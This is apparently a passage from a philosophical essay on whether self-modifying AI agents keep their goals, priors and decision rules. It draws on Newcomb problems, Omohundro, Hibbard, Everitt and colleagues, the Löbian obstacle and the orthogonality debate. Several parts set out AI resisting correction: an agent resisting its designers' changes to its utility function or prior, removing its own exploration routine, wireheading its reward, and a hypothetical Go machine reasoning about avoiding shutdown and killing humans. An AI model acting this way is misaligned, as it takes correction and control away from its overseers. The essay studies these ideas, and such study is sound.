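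The problems stipulate that the agent values dollars, so its goals are not in doubt. The harder question is *when* it should apply its standard. Before Omega's toss, an agent that refuses to pay is $4,950 worse off in expectation, by its own utilities and probabilities. After heads, refusing leaves it $100 better off, by the same utilities and correctly updated probabilities. Someone who says that the agent loses is choosing to judge it from before the toss.

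A symmetrical version of the problem gives the earlier view more support. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would also have paid on the other result. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 each time. A causal agent sees that paying now can't affect Omega's prediction about the other result, so it keeps its $100 and gets nothing more. On both heads and tails, it ends up $9,900 poorer than the agent that pays. An evidential agent would probably pay, since it would take its own payment on heads as a sign of what it would have done on tails. This version therefore counts against causal decision theory more than against conditioning, though a causal agent can still answer that, given what Omega had predicted, paying would have made it $100 poorer.

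In both of these problems, an earlier self using the same decision rule would have wanted the agent to pay. Sometimes there is no earlier self, as when a predictor studies the blueprints of a causal agent and fills the boxes before anyone builds the agent. The prediction is already in the past when the agent first exists, so the agent's own rule never recommends taking one box or becoming an agent that would. If such an agent is making a mistake, it must be by a standard from outside its own rule, such as the wishes of its designers or a claim that one decision rule is correct for every agent.

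## Why most principles survive self-modification

A causal agent replaces its decision rule if it learns in time that a predictor will examine its program. An agent is much less likely to replace its goals or its prior. If the agent that looks after the water pump had full control of its own program, it would ordinarily keep both, even if its prior were bad.

A principle is reflectively stable if an agent that uses it, and is free to replace it, would choose to keep it. To put this exactly, write V_p(q) for the value that an agent with principle p puts on installing q instead, with the rest of the agent unchanged. Then p is reflectively stable if

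V_p(p) ≥ V_p(q)

for every q the agent could install. The subscript is the same on both sides because the agent has only its present standard to judge with. If the two sides are equal, the agent is indifferent and might drift away from p for no reason at all. Stability also depends on circumstances, since the value of installing q depends on what the agent expects to happen afterwards. Causal decision theory is perfectly stable for an agent that looks after pumps and never meets a predictor.

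### Goals

The pump-keeper's best policy, as before, is to replace the pump if it hears a rattle and otherwise run it, which is worth 8.6. Suppose it could rewrite its utility function so that every outcome was worth 10. It would then be content with a flood and have no reason to prefer one act to another, so suppose it left the pump running whatever it heard. By the agent's present utilities, that policy is worth 8, which is 0.6 less than its best policy, so it doesn't make the rewrite.

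The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the general argument in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). A goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future self still pursues it, so a sufficiently intelligent agent will normally try to keep its goals from changing. The agent needn't be attached to its goals in any further sense, because keeping them is a means to achieving them.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, turned this into a theorem. At every step, his agent chooses an action together with the program that will make its next choice. It scores each such pair by expected future utility, using its present utility function and probabilities, and takes the pair with the highest score. The proof that it never switches to another program runs roughly as follows:

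1. Suppose that switching to some other program scored strictly higher than keeping the present one.
2. Then after at least one possible observation, the other program would have to do strictly better than the present one.
3. But after that observation, the present program would itself look through every pair of action and successor, with the same utilities and probabilities, and take the best.
4. No program can do better than the best, so the supposition is false.

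Hibbard assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate and switches only for a strict improvement. He also assumes that the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program. This last assumption matters a good deal for decision rules.

### Three ways to value a rewrite

The pump-keeper turned down the rewrite because it predicted what the new agent would do and judged the result by its own current utilities. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes what happens if an agent gets either step wrong.

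In Everitt and colleagues' model, the agent acts on the world at each step and also chooses its policy for the next step. In a second version, it chooses its next utility function instead. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ reduces the weight of later steps, so the agent's total utility can be at most 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9. The agent can make any change to itself at any time, which is more than a real agent could do. Everitt and colleagues reason that if an agent with that much freedom chooses not to modify itself, one with fewer opportunities won't either. They measure the agent's performance by its original utility function.

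They compare three value functions, which are formulas for scoring what the agent might do. A *hedonistic* value function scores each future outcome by whatever utility function the agent will have by then. An *ignorant* one uses the present utility function but assumes that the present policy will go on choosing the agent's actions, whatever the agent does to itself. A *realistic* one uses the present utility function and takes into account that a modified agent will act differently. The pump-keeper's offer comes out differently under each:

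| Value function | Keep the present utilities | Make everything worth 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | 8.6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Realistic | 8.6 | 8 |

The hedonistic agent changes its own utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove that for such an agent, no policy is better than setting its utility to the maximum for every possible history. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning, but a bug lets it submit a command that resets its utility function to a constant 1. After the reset, it has no reason to play well and might care only about preventing anyone from changing the function back.

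The ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification, so it may damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover that modifies itself by running into a rock and breaking its own computer. An agent that assumed its computer would keep working as before would see nothing wrong with the crash except any effect on its surroundings.

The realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself. If its first policy is optimal by the realistic value function, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimal actions by the original utility function. This improves on Hibbard's theorem, which depends on the agent staying as it is whenever there is a tie. According to Everitt and colleagues, Hibbard's result only establishes that some optimal policy never modifies itself, and the same is true of ignorant agents. Their own result covers every optimal policy, however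 it breaks ties, but only in situations the agent actually reaches. The agent would have no reason to object to a successor programmed to act absurdly in circumstances that will never arise.

In both versions of the model, the agent cannot edit its belief, the function that assigns a probability to each possible next observation. Everitt and colleagues also assume that self-modification doesn't affect these probabilities, so after the same outward acts, the agent expects the same observations however it has changed its own program. The theorem is still relevant to priors because the agent can install any policy that has a name, including one that an agent with a different prior would follow. A realistic agent will install that policy only if it does equally well when judged by the agent's current belief.

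### Priors

An agent that cares only about accuracy has its own reason to keep its probabilities. Suppose it is 70% confident of rain, and it measures its error by the square of the distance between its credence (its degree of confidence) and the truth, which counts as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If it changed its credence to x, it would now expect a loss of

0.7 × (1 − x)² + 0.3 × x² = 0.21 + (x − 0.7)²

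An agent that assigns a claim a probability of 0.7, and is scored by squared error, expects a loss of 0.21 if it keeps that probability and 0.25 if it moves to 0.5. Any move raises its expected loss by the square of the distance moved. An agent that starts at 0.5 also expects to do better by staying, with a loss of 0.25 compared with 0.29 if it moves to 0.7.

In "Immodest Inductive Methods" (1971), David Lewis called a method of forming beliefs immodest if, by its own estimates, no rival is more accurate. Lewis thought that nobody could fully trust a method that wasn't immodest, and compared such a method to a consumer magazine that advises its readers to buy a different one. In 2006 Hilary Greaves and David Wallace extended the idea from credences to rules for changing them. They showed that, for a wide range of measures of accuracy, an agent that plans ahead expects its credences to be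 most accurate if it updates them by conditioning on new evidence.

The pump-keeper can check this before it listens. It has to choose what credence x to give "worn" if it hears a rattle. The probability of a rattle with "worn" true is 0.18, and with "worn" false it is 0.12, so this choice contributes 0.18 × (1 − x)² + 0.12 × x² to its expected loss. The sum is lowest at x = 0.18/0.30 = 0.60, which is the credence it would get by conditioning on the rattle.

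These results depend on how the agent measures error. If it used the plain distance from the truth instead of the square, an agent with a credence of 0.7 in rain would expect an error of 0.42 by keeping that credence and only 0.30 by becoming certain of rain. It would make itself certain, and would then expect an error of zero. Statisticians call a measure strictly proper if it never gives an agent a reason to change its credence in this way. Choosing a proper measure because it makes credences stable would be circular in an argument that stable credences are good.

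An agent that cares about pumps, and not about accuracy as such, will usually protect its prior anyway. Recall the second pump-keeper, which starts out thinking that one pump in twenty is worn and therefore never replaces one. Each agent can work out what it would lose by taking over the other's prior:

| Policy | Value by the prior of 0.20 | Value by the prior of 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace after a rattle, otherwise run | 8.6 | 9.2 |
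| Always run the pump | 8 | 9.5 |

The first agent expects to lose 0.6 by the exchange and the second expects to lose 0.3. Both therefore keep their priors, although their figures for the proportion of worn pumps can't both be right. Every coherent prior passes this test, so an agent learns nothing from passing it about whether its own prior is any good.

The same calculation applies when a designer tries to correct the second agent's figure. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to change a badly specified utility function, and this agent has much the same motive to resist a new prior. It could still learn from the designer if it thought her well informed about pumps. An agent that is 70% confident of rain would copy the credence of a perfect forecaster, because it expects that to reduce its loss to zero. But it would be accepting the forecast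 as evidence, and conditioning on it would have the same result, leaving in place the prior that determines how far the agent trusts forecasters.

Hibbard considers the worry that his theorem stops an agent from ever improving its predictions. He answers that an agent can't evaluate a more accurate model by predicting the future with its current one, and has to learn the better model from its history, which his agents do all the time. This is a good answer for ordinary learning. But his agent learns by weighing each possible model's fit with the history against its prior probability, and it never reconsiders the prior probabilities.

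Self-modification can even remove a safeguard against a bad prior. An agent whose prior makes it afraid to leave a poor position may escape if its designers have made it explore at random. But Everitt and colleagues point out that exploration usually lowers expected utility by the agent's own estimate, so a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring. In the earlier example, the agent valued staying at 0.1 and leaving at 0.05. If it could edit its own program, it would remove the routine that would occasionally make it leave, and lose its only way of finding out that leaving is actually worth 1.

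### Why a causal decision rule is less secure

Hibbard's proof works because the agent will score its options the same way after the next observation as it does now. A causal agent facing Newcomb's predictor doesn't meet this condition, since on Monday morning it treats the contents of box B as an effect of its program, and on Tuesday it treats them as fixed.

Both theorems exclude such cases by assumption. In Hibbard's framework the environment can't read the agent's program, but the predictor in these cases does. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, what the agent sees can't depend on how it has modified itself, but here an agent that rewrites itself before noon will probably find a million dollars in the box. The theorems therefore don't cover the causal agent's decision to write the successor known as son-of-CDT, so they don't conflict with it.

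The causal agent could get the million without changing its goals or its prior. Its utilities are right for an agent that wants money, and its beliefs about the predictor are accurate. The obstacle is its decision rule, which selects an act based on those utilities and beliefs.

### The Gödel machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, which is designed to change itself as freely as possible. It runs one program that interacts with its environment and another that searches for proofs. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its software, its utility function and whatever its designers know about the environment. When the search finds a proof that a particular rewrite would bring more expected utility than carrying on as before, the machine makes the rewrite.

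Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its software, including the part that searches for proofs. It could even rewrite its utility function, but Hibbard quotes Schmidhuber's condition that the machine must first prove this "useful according to the present utility function." It must also prove that a change is strictly better than no change, so it never makes a change that is only equally good.

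A Gödel machine's starting axioms determine what it can prove. Suppose one controls the pump, and its axioms say that one pump in twenty is worn. The best policy under that assumption is to run the pump whether or not it rattles, so listening for rattles never changes what the machine does. If operating the listening device lowers utility by even 0.1 units, the machine can prove that it would gain by scrapping the device. But if one pump in five is actually worn, the device is worth 0.6 units to an agent with the right prior, and the machine will have scrapped it on the basis of a proof that follows correctly from its axioms.

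A Gödel machine is about as free to rewrite itself as a machine could be. It could even replace its axioms, since they are part of its software, but only after proving from the old ones that the change would increase its expected utility. This freedom gives it no more reason to doubt the figure of one in twenty than an agent with no access to its own code would have.

### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that insists on proof may be unable to approve even a successor that shares all its principles. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff describe this difficulty in "Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle" (2013). Their agent acts only when its proof system proves that the act meets the agent's goal. The difficulty arises when the agent considers building a successor that works the same way but may be faster or better informed.

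The agent can't check each act in advance, because it doesn't know which ones the successor will choose. It has to argue in general terms:

1. The successor will do something only if T proves that doing it is good.
2. If T proves that an act is good, the act is good.
3. So whatever the successor does will be good.

The agent trusts T in every decision it makes, so the second step looks harmless. But to build the successor, it must prove that step within T, and a 1955 theorem by the logician Martin Löb is an obstacle. Löb showed that any consistent system T that includes basic arithmetic proves "if T proves S, then S" only for statements S that T already proves.

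Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose that T proves "if T proves S, then S". If we add the denial of S to T, the enlarged system can prove that T does not prove S. But T fails to prove S only if adding the denial of S leads to no contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it is inconsistent. The denial of S therefore contradicts T, so T proves S.

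So the agent could establish the second step for a given act only if it had already proved that the act was good, in which case it would not need the general argument. A designer can't solve this by adding the second step to T as an axiom, because that makes a new system, T₁, which proves that T is trustworthy but can't prove that T₁ is. An agent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T, but that successor can approve only one that uses a weaker system. With ten such layers, the line of successors could continue for ten generations, each using a weaker system than the one before.

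None of this gives the agent reason to think that T is unreliable. The agent can't approve the successor because it can't complete a proof, and this would be true even if T were flawless. The obstacle therefore limits self-modification without helping the agent find mistakes. It might even lead an agent to replace a sound proof system with a weaker one because it can prove the weaker one safe.

Later work mostly relaxes the demand for proof. "Logical Induction" (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. They prove that, roughly speaking, the procedure comes to trust its own future probabilities, whereas no consistent proof system can trust its own theorems in this way. Because the result concerns only beliefs, it doesn't fully explain when an agent should approve a successor.

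The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, doesn't use proofs. It is a coding program built around a language model, and it rewrites its own code and keeps versions that do well on programming tests. On one set of tests its score rose from 20% to 50%. Because it never tries to prove that a new version is trustworthy, Löb's theorem doesn't apply to it, but it also has no guarantee that a version that passes the tests will do well at anything else. The researchers kept the language model and the tests fixed, so although the system changed a great deal about how it worked, its changes were always judged by the same outside standard.

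### Agents that optimise imperfectly

The theorems about stable goals assume an agent that always finds the best option. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) instead considers an agent that may choose any option whose expected value is within a small amount ε of the best.

If such an agent can't modify itself, it never falls more than ε short, however long it runs. If it can, the possible shortfall grows. A loss of δ at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) × δ at the start, because the agent discounts the future. The agent may therefore accept a change at the start that costs up to ε/γ^(t−1) at step t. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the worst case develops like this:

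| Step | Possible shortfall, out of a maximum of 10 |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10 |

An agent that is almost perfect at first could thus install a program that will be useless from step 67 on, because after discounting it values the loss at less than 0.01. This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that such agents will typically deteriorate this much. They also note that someone who cared so little about the distant future would have no reason to object. The loss matters if the designers care about the long run and added discounting only to make the agent's calculations manageable.

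Tětek and colleagues argue that an agent that knows it is careless wouldn't necessarily be able to allow for its errors, since its reasoning about them would be subject to the same errors.

Tětek and colleagues get a very different result for an agent that optimises perfectly but starts with slightly wrong beliefs or a slightly wrong utility function. Suppose the probabilities it gives to its next observation are always off by up to 0.01. With the same discount factor, it can fall short by as much as 1.65 out of 10. If its utility function is off by 0.01, the shortfall can be up to 0.2. Neither figure grows over time, because the agent won't make a change that looks bad according to its own slightly faulty beliefs and utility function. The paper presents this as reassuring, and for safety it is. It is less encouraging for revision, since the agent has no motive to correct its mistaken belief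 either.

Imperfect agents can therefore lose their foundational principles, but only by accident. Some of the accidental changes might be improvements, but the agent wouldn't have made them for that reason, and it would be just as likely to lose them again.

### Agents under threat or in receipt of a bribe

*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) describes a perfect optimiser that gives up its only goal, which is to maximise the number of paperclips. It is captured by a more powerful machine that aims to preserve ecosystems and can read its source code. The captor orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, the captor will destroy it, along with every paperclip the captor comes across. If it obeys, the captor will make and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The optimiser calculates that obeying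 leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

The goal was unstable in that situation because someone else's behaviour depended on whether the machine had it. Häggström says the bargain works on agents that use causal or evidential decision theory, but apparently not on those that use functional decision theory. The latter would refuse, just as they refuse to pay the blackmailer, because a captor that foresees a refusal has no reason to make the threat.

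A bribe can shift a prior in the same way. If the first pump-keeper is offered one unit of utility to change its prior from 0.20 to 0.05, it accepts, because by its present prior it expects to lose only 0.6 from the change. It then believes that one pump in twenty is worn, thinks its old policy was too cautious, and would expect to lose 0.3 by changing back. The same bribe would move the second pump-keeper from 0.05 to 0.20, since it expects to lose only 0.3. If one pump in five really is worn, the first agent has given up a true belief and the second has gained one, though neither considered how many pumps are worn when it accepted.

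Agents approve these changes themselves, for reasons unrelated to whether the old principle was right. Häggström thinks a superintelligent machine would rarely or never change its final goals except in special strategic situations like these. How rare these situations would be depends on how often capable agents can read one another's programs, which his argument leaves open.

### Is it irrational to drop a goal?

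In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) question whether rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing ends for good reasons). Omohundro's argument relies only on means-rationality. They argue that an agent never violates means-rationality by abandoning a goal, because it fails to achieve the goal only after the goal has stopped being its own.

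For instance, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it. She abandons this goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. Although this violates her old goal, on this account she has never violated a goal while she held it.

A critic in a LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* offers a similar case. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. On the first day she can press a button to keep this goal, and she knows that otherwise she will lose it overnight and leave the wall unfinished. She doesn't press it. The critic argues that she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants a blue wall and has passed up a necessary means of getting one. Southan and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection and answer that setting oneself up to fail is permissible if one will no longer have the goal when the failure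 comes. The critic responds that neglecting the necessary means is irrational whether or not any failure follows.

The critic seems to be right if wanting a blue wall includes caring whether the wall ends up blue. But Southan defines a goal only as an end that an agent intends to bring about, and another reader suspected that the whole dispute depends on whether something so unlike a desire should count as a goal. Readers also compared the argument to the hedonistic agent, which judges each moment by the goal it will have then. Southan rejected the comparison because the paper doesn't predict that any agent will change its goals, and claims only that doing so would not make an agent irrational.

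For an expected-utility maximiser, the dispute makes no practical difference. It uses its present utility function to value what happens on Tuesday and picks the option with the highest expected value, so it keeps its goal because keeping it scores higher. Southan accepts that preserving a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that there may be other grounds for expecting a superintelligence to keep its goals. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow uses decision theory to reach a similar but qualified conclusion, that even if an agent's basic desires were picked at random, instrumental rationality would bias it towards preserving them. This bias allows for exceptions such as the paperclip bargain.

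### Power without a motive

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip machine, being so intelligent, couldn't look past its narrow outlook and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström replied that a machine that did this would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier by some deeper measure. This is the regress argument again, applied to goals, and he admits that it is somewhat circular because it assumes that a mind can have a fixed final goal. He allows that the machine might change its mind if there were objective moral truths, if any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and if knowing them compelled it to act.

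A correct prior would need similar help. Even if one prior is right for every mind, as Dai supposed, an agent with a different one has to recognise this and be moved by it, and its expected-utility calculation doesn't lead it to do either. Access to its own source code doesn't change this, because an agent can be able to revise a principle and have no motive to do so. The pump-keeper can change any line of its program and leaves its prior as it is. The causal agent on Monday morning does have a motive, since it would pay up to $979,000 for a way to change its program, but it might not have one.

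Stability could still be weak evidence for a principle if mistaken principles tended to be unstable. Yudkowsky and Soares take this view of decision rules, although Parfit's distinction between rational acts and useful dispositions casts doubt on it. The stability of a coherent prior, however, is no evidence that it is correct, because a mistaken one would be just as stable. An agent could spend a thousand years inspecting a mistaken prior, with every means of changing it, and find no reason to do so.

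## Whether general intelligence includes reflection on one's principles

It is odd to call an agent intelligent if it examines a mistaken prior for a thousand years and sees nothing wrong with it. Several philosophers hold that a truly general intelligence would be able to question its own standards, as people do. They are mostly writing about goals rather than priors, and are arguing against a thesis of the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

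### Bostrom's thesis and a wider one

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) presents the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. On this view, a superbly intelligent machine could care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. The word "almost" allows for exceptions. A very simple system might not have room for a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

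Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general." He separates this from the question of whether an agent with bizarre preferences is fully rational. He borrows Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except for any that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still plan very well. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, an agent might be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense but unable to fully understand them.

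The wider thesis is that any level of intelligence could go with more or less any prior or decision rule. This doesn't follow from the thesis about goals, because an agent uses its prior to make predictions, and skill at prediction is part of what Bostrom means by intelligence. The minds that Yudkowsky imagined, which expect a thing to be less likely the more often it has happened, would predict terribly in a world like ours, however fast they could think. The wider thesis therefore needs an exception for every prior that ruins an agent's predictions and every decision rule that ruins its choices, which is a much larger exception than the one for goals. The remaining claim is that an agent could be highly capable despite a less damaging mistake in its prior or decision rule, and be unable to see that mistake.

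Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, defended the thesis about goals with arguments that only partly carry over. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, he points out that AIXI works with any reward signal. Its prior can't be changed as freely, because AIXI may receive almost no reward if its prior is dogmatic.

Another of his arguments uses an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Suppose we connect one to an agent of ordinary human ability that has some goal G. The agent asks what would happen if it took each available action, and picks the one that best achieves G. Together they amount to a superintelligent agent with the goal G, whatever G is.

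The same construction works for rival decision rules. The agent could ask what each act would cause, or what it should expect on learning that it had done the act, and a good enough Oracle could answer either question. The construction doesn't work for priors, because an agent that acts on the Oracle's predictions no longer relies on its own prior, and an agent whose prior makes it distrust the Oracle gains nothing from being connected to it.

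### How far the frame can widen

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the orthogonality thesis is true only of a limited kind of intelligence. Their target is a standard argument that AI could wipe out humanity. Its premises are that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both premises, but think that the word "intelligence" has a different meaning in each, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

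1. When people say that a superintelligent machine would escape human control, they have in mind general intelligence, which is the human sort but much more of it.
2. A general intelligence can step outside the task it is doing, look at the wider situation, and reconsider what the problem is. Müller and Cannon describe this as widening the frame.
3. Nothing principled stops the frame from widening until it takes in the agent's own goals.
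4. A general intelligence could therefore reflect on its goals and revise them.
5. So the orthogonality thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to goals that something else has supplied.

Chess illustrates the second step. An ordinary chess program searches for good moves and has no information about the world beyond the board. Omohundro imagined a chess computer that also seeks more computing power and a secure supply of electricity, and that might kill everyone as the safest way to keep winning. Such a machine could be an existential risk, but only because the actions it considers are no longer limited to moves on a board. People can widen the frame further. An adult playing a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to have fun, and lose on purpose. Müller and Cannon also compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out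 his orders, with a general, who has to judge which battles matter and may choose to lose one to win the war.

To support the third step, they imagine a vastly improved Go-playing machine and list fourteen thoughts it might have. On the view they are criticising, four of these are accessible to the machine and ten are not. Some examples:

| Accessible | Not accessible |
| --- | --- |
| I could win by bribing my opponent, so I will rob a bank to pay her. | Winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery. |
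| I can't win if someone turns me off. | Some things are more important than my winning at Go. |
| The more I dominate the world, the better my chances. | Dominating the world may cause suffering and violate rights. |
| I should kill all humans, because that would help me win. | Killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. |

The line between the columns looks arbitrary to Müller and Cannon. A machine that can see how a bank robbery is relevant to a game of Go is already thinking about matters far outside Go, and they ask why it couldn't also see that reflecting on its goals might be worthwhile.

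The argument does not cover priors or decision rules, but it extends to them easily. An agent that can ask whether its camera is dirty, its memory faulty or its arithmetic right has begun to check its own machinery. Its prior is another part of that machinery, and it is hard to say why the agent should not check that too.

However, one fairly natural limit is that the frame may widen only as far as this helps the machine win. Everything in the left-hand column fits this limit. The machine thinks about electricity because a power cut would stop it playing, and about banks because money would buy a victory. The adult who loses to a child doesn't obviously break the pattern either, since she presumably cared about the child's enjoyment before the game began. If usefulness sets the limit, the frame includes a principle only when questioning that principle serves the agent's goals.

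### Considering a thought and accepting it

Müller and Cannon consider four ways in which a general intelligence might fail to exchange its goals for better ones. They think all four conflict with the plain fact that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. Häggström goes through the four in turn and comes to a different view:

- *It can't reflect on its goals.* He rejects this, because people can do it, and a superintelligence is by definition better than people at nearly everything of this kind.
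- *It can, but it wouldn't.* He leaves this open. People find it useful to take a detached look at their lives now and then, but whether a machine would examine its final goals may depend on how its designers built it.
- *It would reflect, but never revise.* He accepts this apart from rare exceptions like the paperclip bargain, because a machine judges any new goal by its present one.
- *It would revise its goals, but not act on the new ones.* He rejects this too, because a machine's goal is by definition whatever it acts to bring about.

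So he agrees that the machine could have the thoughts in the right-hand column. To explain why these thoughts might not change its conduct, he distinguishes two senses of "accessible". A claim is weakly accessible to an agent if the agent can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the agent can also conclude that it is true. Greater intelligence can make a claim *less* accessible in the strong sense. His example is the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, which an intelligent agent can consider but will reject because it is false.

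Häggström thinks the Go-player would, for the same reason, reject the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. To a machine that values only winning, "negative utility" means fewer wins. The phrase "other things being equal" holds the number of wins fixed, so by the machine's measure the killing has zero utility and the claim is false. If we instead define utility as pleasure minus suffering, the machine might agree that the claim is true, but it would have no reason to care.

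This answers the complaint that the line is arbitrary. The machine can think about everything in both columns, and it accepts the left-hand thoughts and acts on them because they bear on winning. But the answer depends on defining evaluative words by the agent's own goal, which a moral realist would refuse to do. Häggström's argument would fail if there were moral truths that every sufficiently intelligent agent discovers and obeys, a combination he calls the Moral Realism Tall Order.

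He also replies that human flexibility about goals need not be a mark of intelligence, because it may come from not knowing clearly what we want. His closest human comparison for a machine with a single clear goal is a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose. The comparison illustrates that single-mindedness can go with resourceful planning.

Häggström's defence is less successful for priors. The second pump-keeper starts out thinking that one pump in twenty is worn, in a place where the true figure is one in five. The meaning of "negative utility" is supposed to change with the agent's goal, but "one pump in five is worn" means the same thing whatever the agent's prior, and it is true. By Häggström's account, intelligence involves being able to accept true claims as well as avoid false ones, so an agent that can never accept this one has fallen short. The same goes for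 the machine with the universal prior when somebody hands it a halting oracle. The machine can consider whether the device is a true oracle but can never give that hypothesis any probability. In his terms, the hypothesis is weakly but not strongly accessible to the machine, and not because the hypothesis is false.

Decision rules are more like goals in this respect. A causal agent rejects the claim that taking only box B is the better choice in Newcomb's problem. If "better" means what the agent means by it, that the choice would cause a better outcome, the claim is false and the agent is right to reject it. The agent has missed something only if there is a fact about which choice is better that doesn't depend on its own decision rule.

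### Goals that depend on beliefs

Another philosopher, Wolfhart Totschnig, argues that intelligence and goals are less separable than Bostrom supposes. Engineers call a machine autonomous if it can pursue a fixed goal without human guidance, but his *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020) explains that philosophers usually reserve the word for an agent that chooses its own goal. Totschnig holds that a general artificial intelligence could be autonomous in the philosophers' sense. The usual argument against this is that changing a final goal never serves that goal. He replies that this argument treats the goal as separate from the agent's understanding of the world, when both the meaning and the validity of a goal depend on that understanding.

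His point about meaning starts from an example by the philosopher Steve Petersen. Suppose a machine has used up all the paper in the universe, and everyone who might have used a paperclip, in order to make paperclips. It is unclear whether the objects it makes are still paperclips if nobody could ever use one. A machine that decided they weren't would have to stop well before that point. A more technical definition wouldn't settle such questions for good. The definition of the metre refers to light, a vacuum and the second, so it relies on physical theories that could turn out to be confused. If someone today had to pursue a goal stated in terms of phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released, she would have to decide whether to give up or to work out what the people who set the goal would have wanted had they known better.

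This is a good argument, and it also applies to some foundational principles. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers what its acts would cause, so an agent that changed its view of causation could start choosing differently while following the same rule. For example, it would cooperate with its copies if it came to count what they do among the effects of its own choice. A prior that divides pumps into "worn" and "sound" would need restating if engineers discovered that wear was several unrelated conditions. The universal prior is harder to reinterpret because its hypotheses are just programs that assign probabilities to strings of bits.

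But reinterpreting a principle is different from finding a mistake in it. Totschnig grants that his opponents could say the goal nominally stays the same throughout, but he replies that for practical purposes the machine would still be deciding what its goal is. He also thinks nobody could predict where the process would lead. If he is right, we have no particular reason to expect reinterpretation to improve a bad principle.

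He also argues that a general intelligence would understand what goals are, and so would know that a goal has no authority or relevance unless it furthers some value or principle. It would therefore adopt a goal only if the goal seemed valid by the values it recognised. He adds that we should expect it to change its original goal whether values come from the objective world, reason, the agent's evolution or its own will.

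Häggström's distinction raises a problem for Totschnig's view. A machine could know everything philosophers believe about the validity of goals and still choose acts by their expected utility, because that calculation doesn't consider whether the utility function is valid. Totschnig could reply that such a machine isn't a general intelligence, but this would only describe how he uses the term and wouldn't reduce what the machine can achieve.

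Totschnig, like Müller and Cannon, takes human beings as the model of general intelligence, and he accuses his opponents of modelling future AI on today's programs. In a blog post on Totschnig's article, Segerdahl (2022) suspects that the whole discussion is guided by an unspoken norm that one should project the *right* human self-image onto future machines, and he asks whether this is a meaningful aim at all. His doubt is reasonable, because humans are the only general intelligences we know of, and we can't tell from a single example which of their traits come from being generally intelligent and which from being human.

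### Why accuracy is different

Consider two agents that both keep the pump running whether or not it rattles. One is the mistaken pump-keeper, whose prior probability for "worn" is 0.05. The other has the correct figure of 0.20 but minds floods less, and values a flood at 4 where the first agent values it at 0. In both cases a sound pump that keeps running is worth 10 and a replacement is worth 6. If one pump in five really is worn, they do as follows by their own utilities:

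| Agent | Value of always running the pump | Value of its best policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thinks worn pumps are rare | 8 | 8.6 |
| Minds floods less | 8.8 | 8.8 |

The agent with the unusual goal and the agent with the mistaken prior act identically. But the first does as well as it possibly could, while the second falls 0.6 short by its own standard. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, a mistaken belief often reduces an agent's capability, but an unusual goal does not.

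Accurate beliefs and good choices help an agent get almost anything it might want. Häggström makes a similar point in a footnote, saying that rationality seems useful for nearly any final goal, so working out which decision theory is truly rational may be crucial for predicting how a superintelligent machine would reason. An agent that considers every question useful to its goal should therefore also examine its prior. An agent trying to prevent floods has reason to ask whether its prior is accurate, just as an agent trying to win at Go has reason to ask whether someone could turn it off. Except in special cases, asking whether preventing floods is the right goal doesn't help it prevent floods. The argument that general intelligence includes reflection on one's principles is therefore considerably stronger for priors than for goals.

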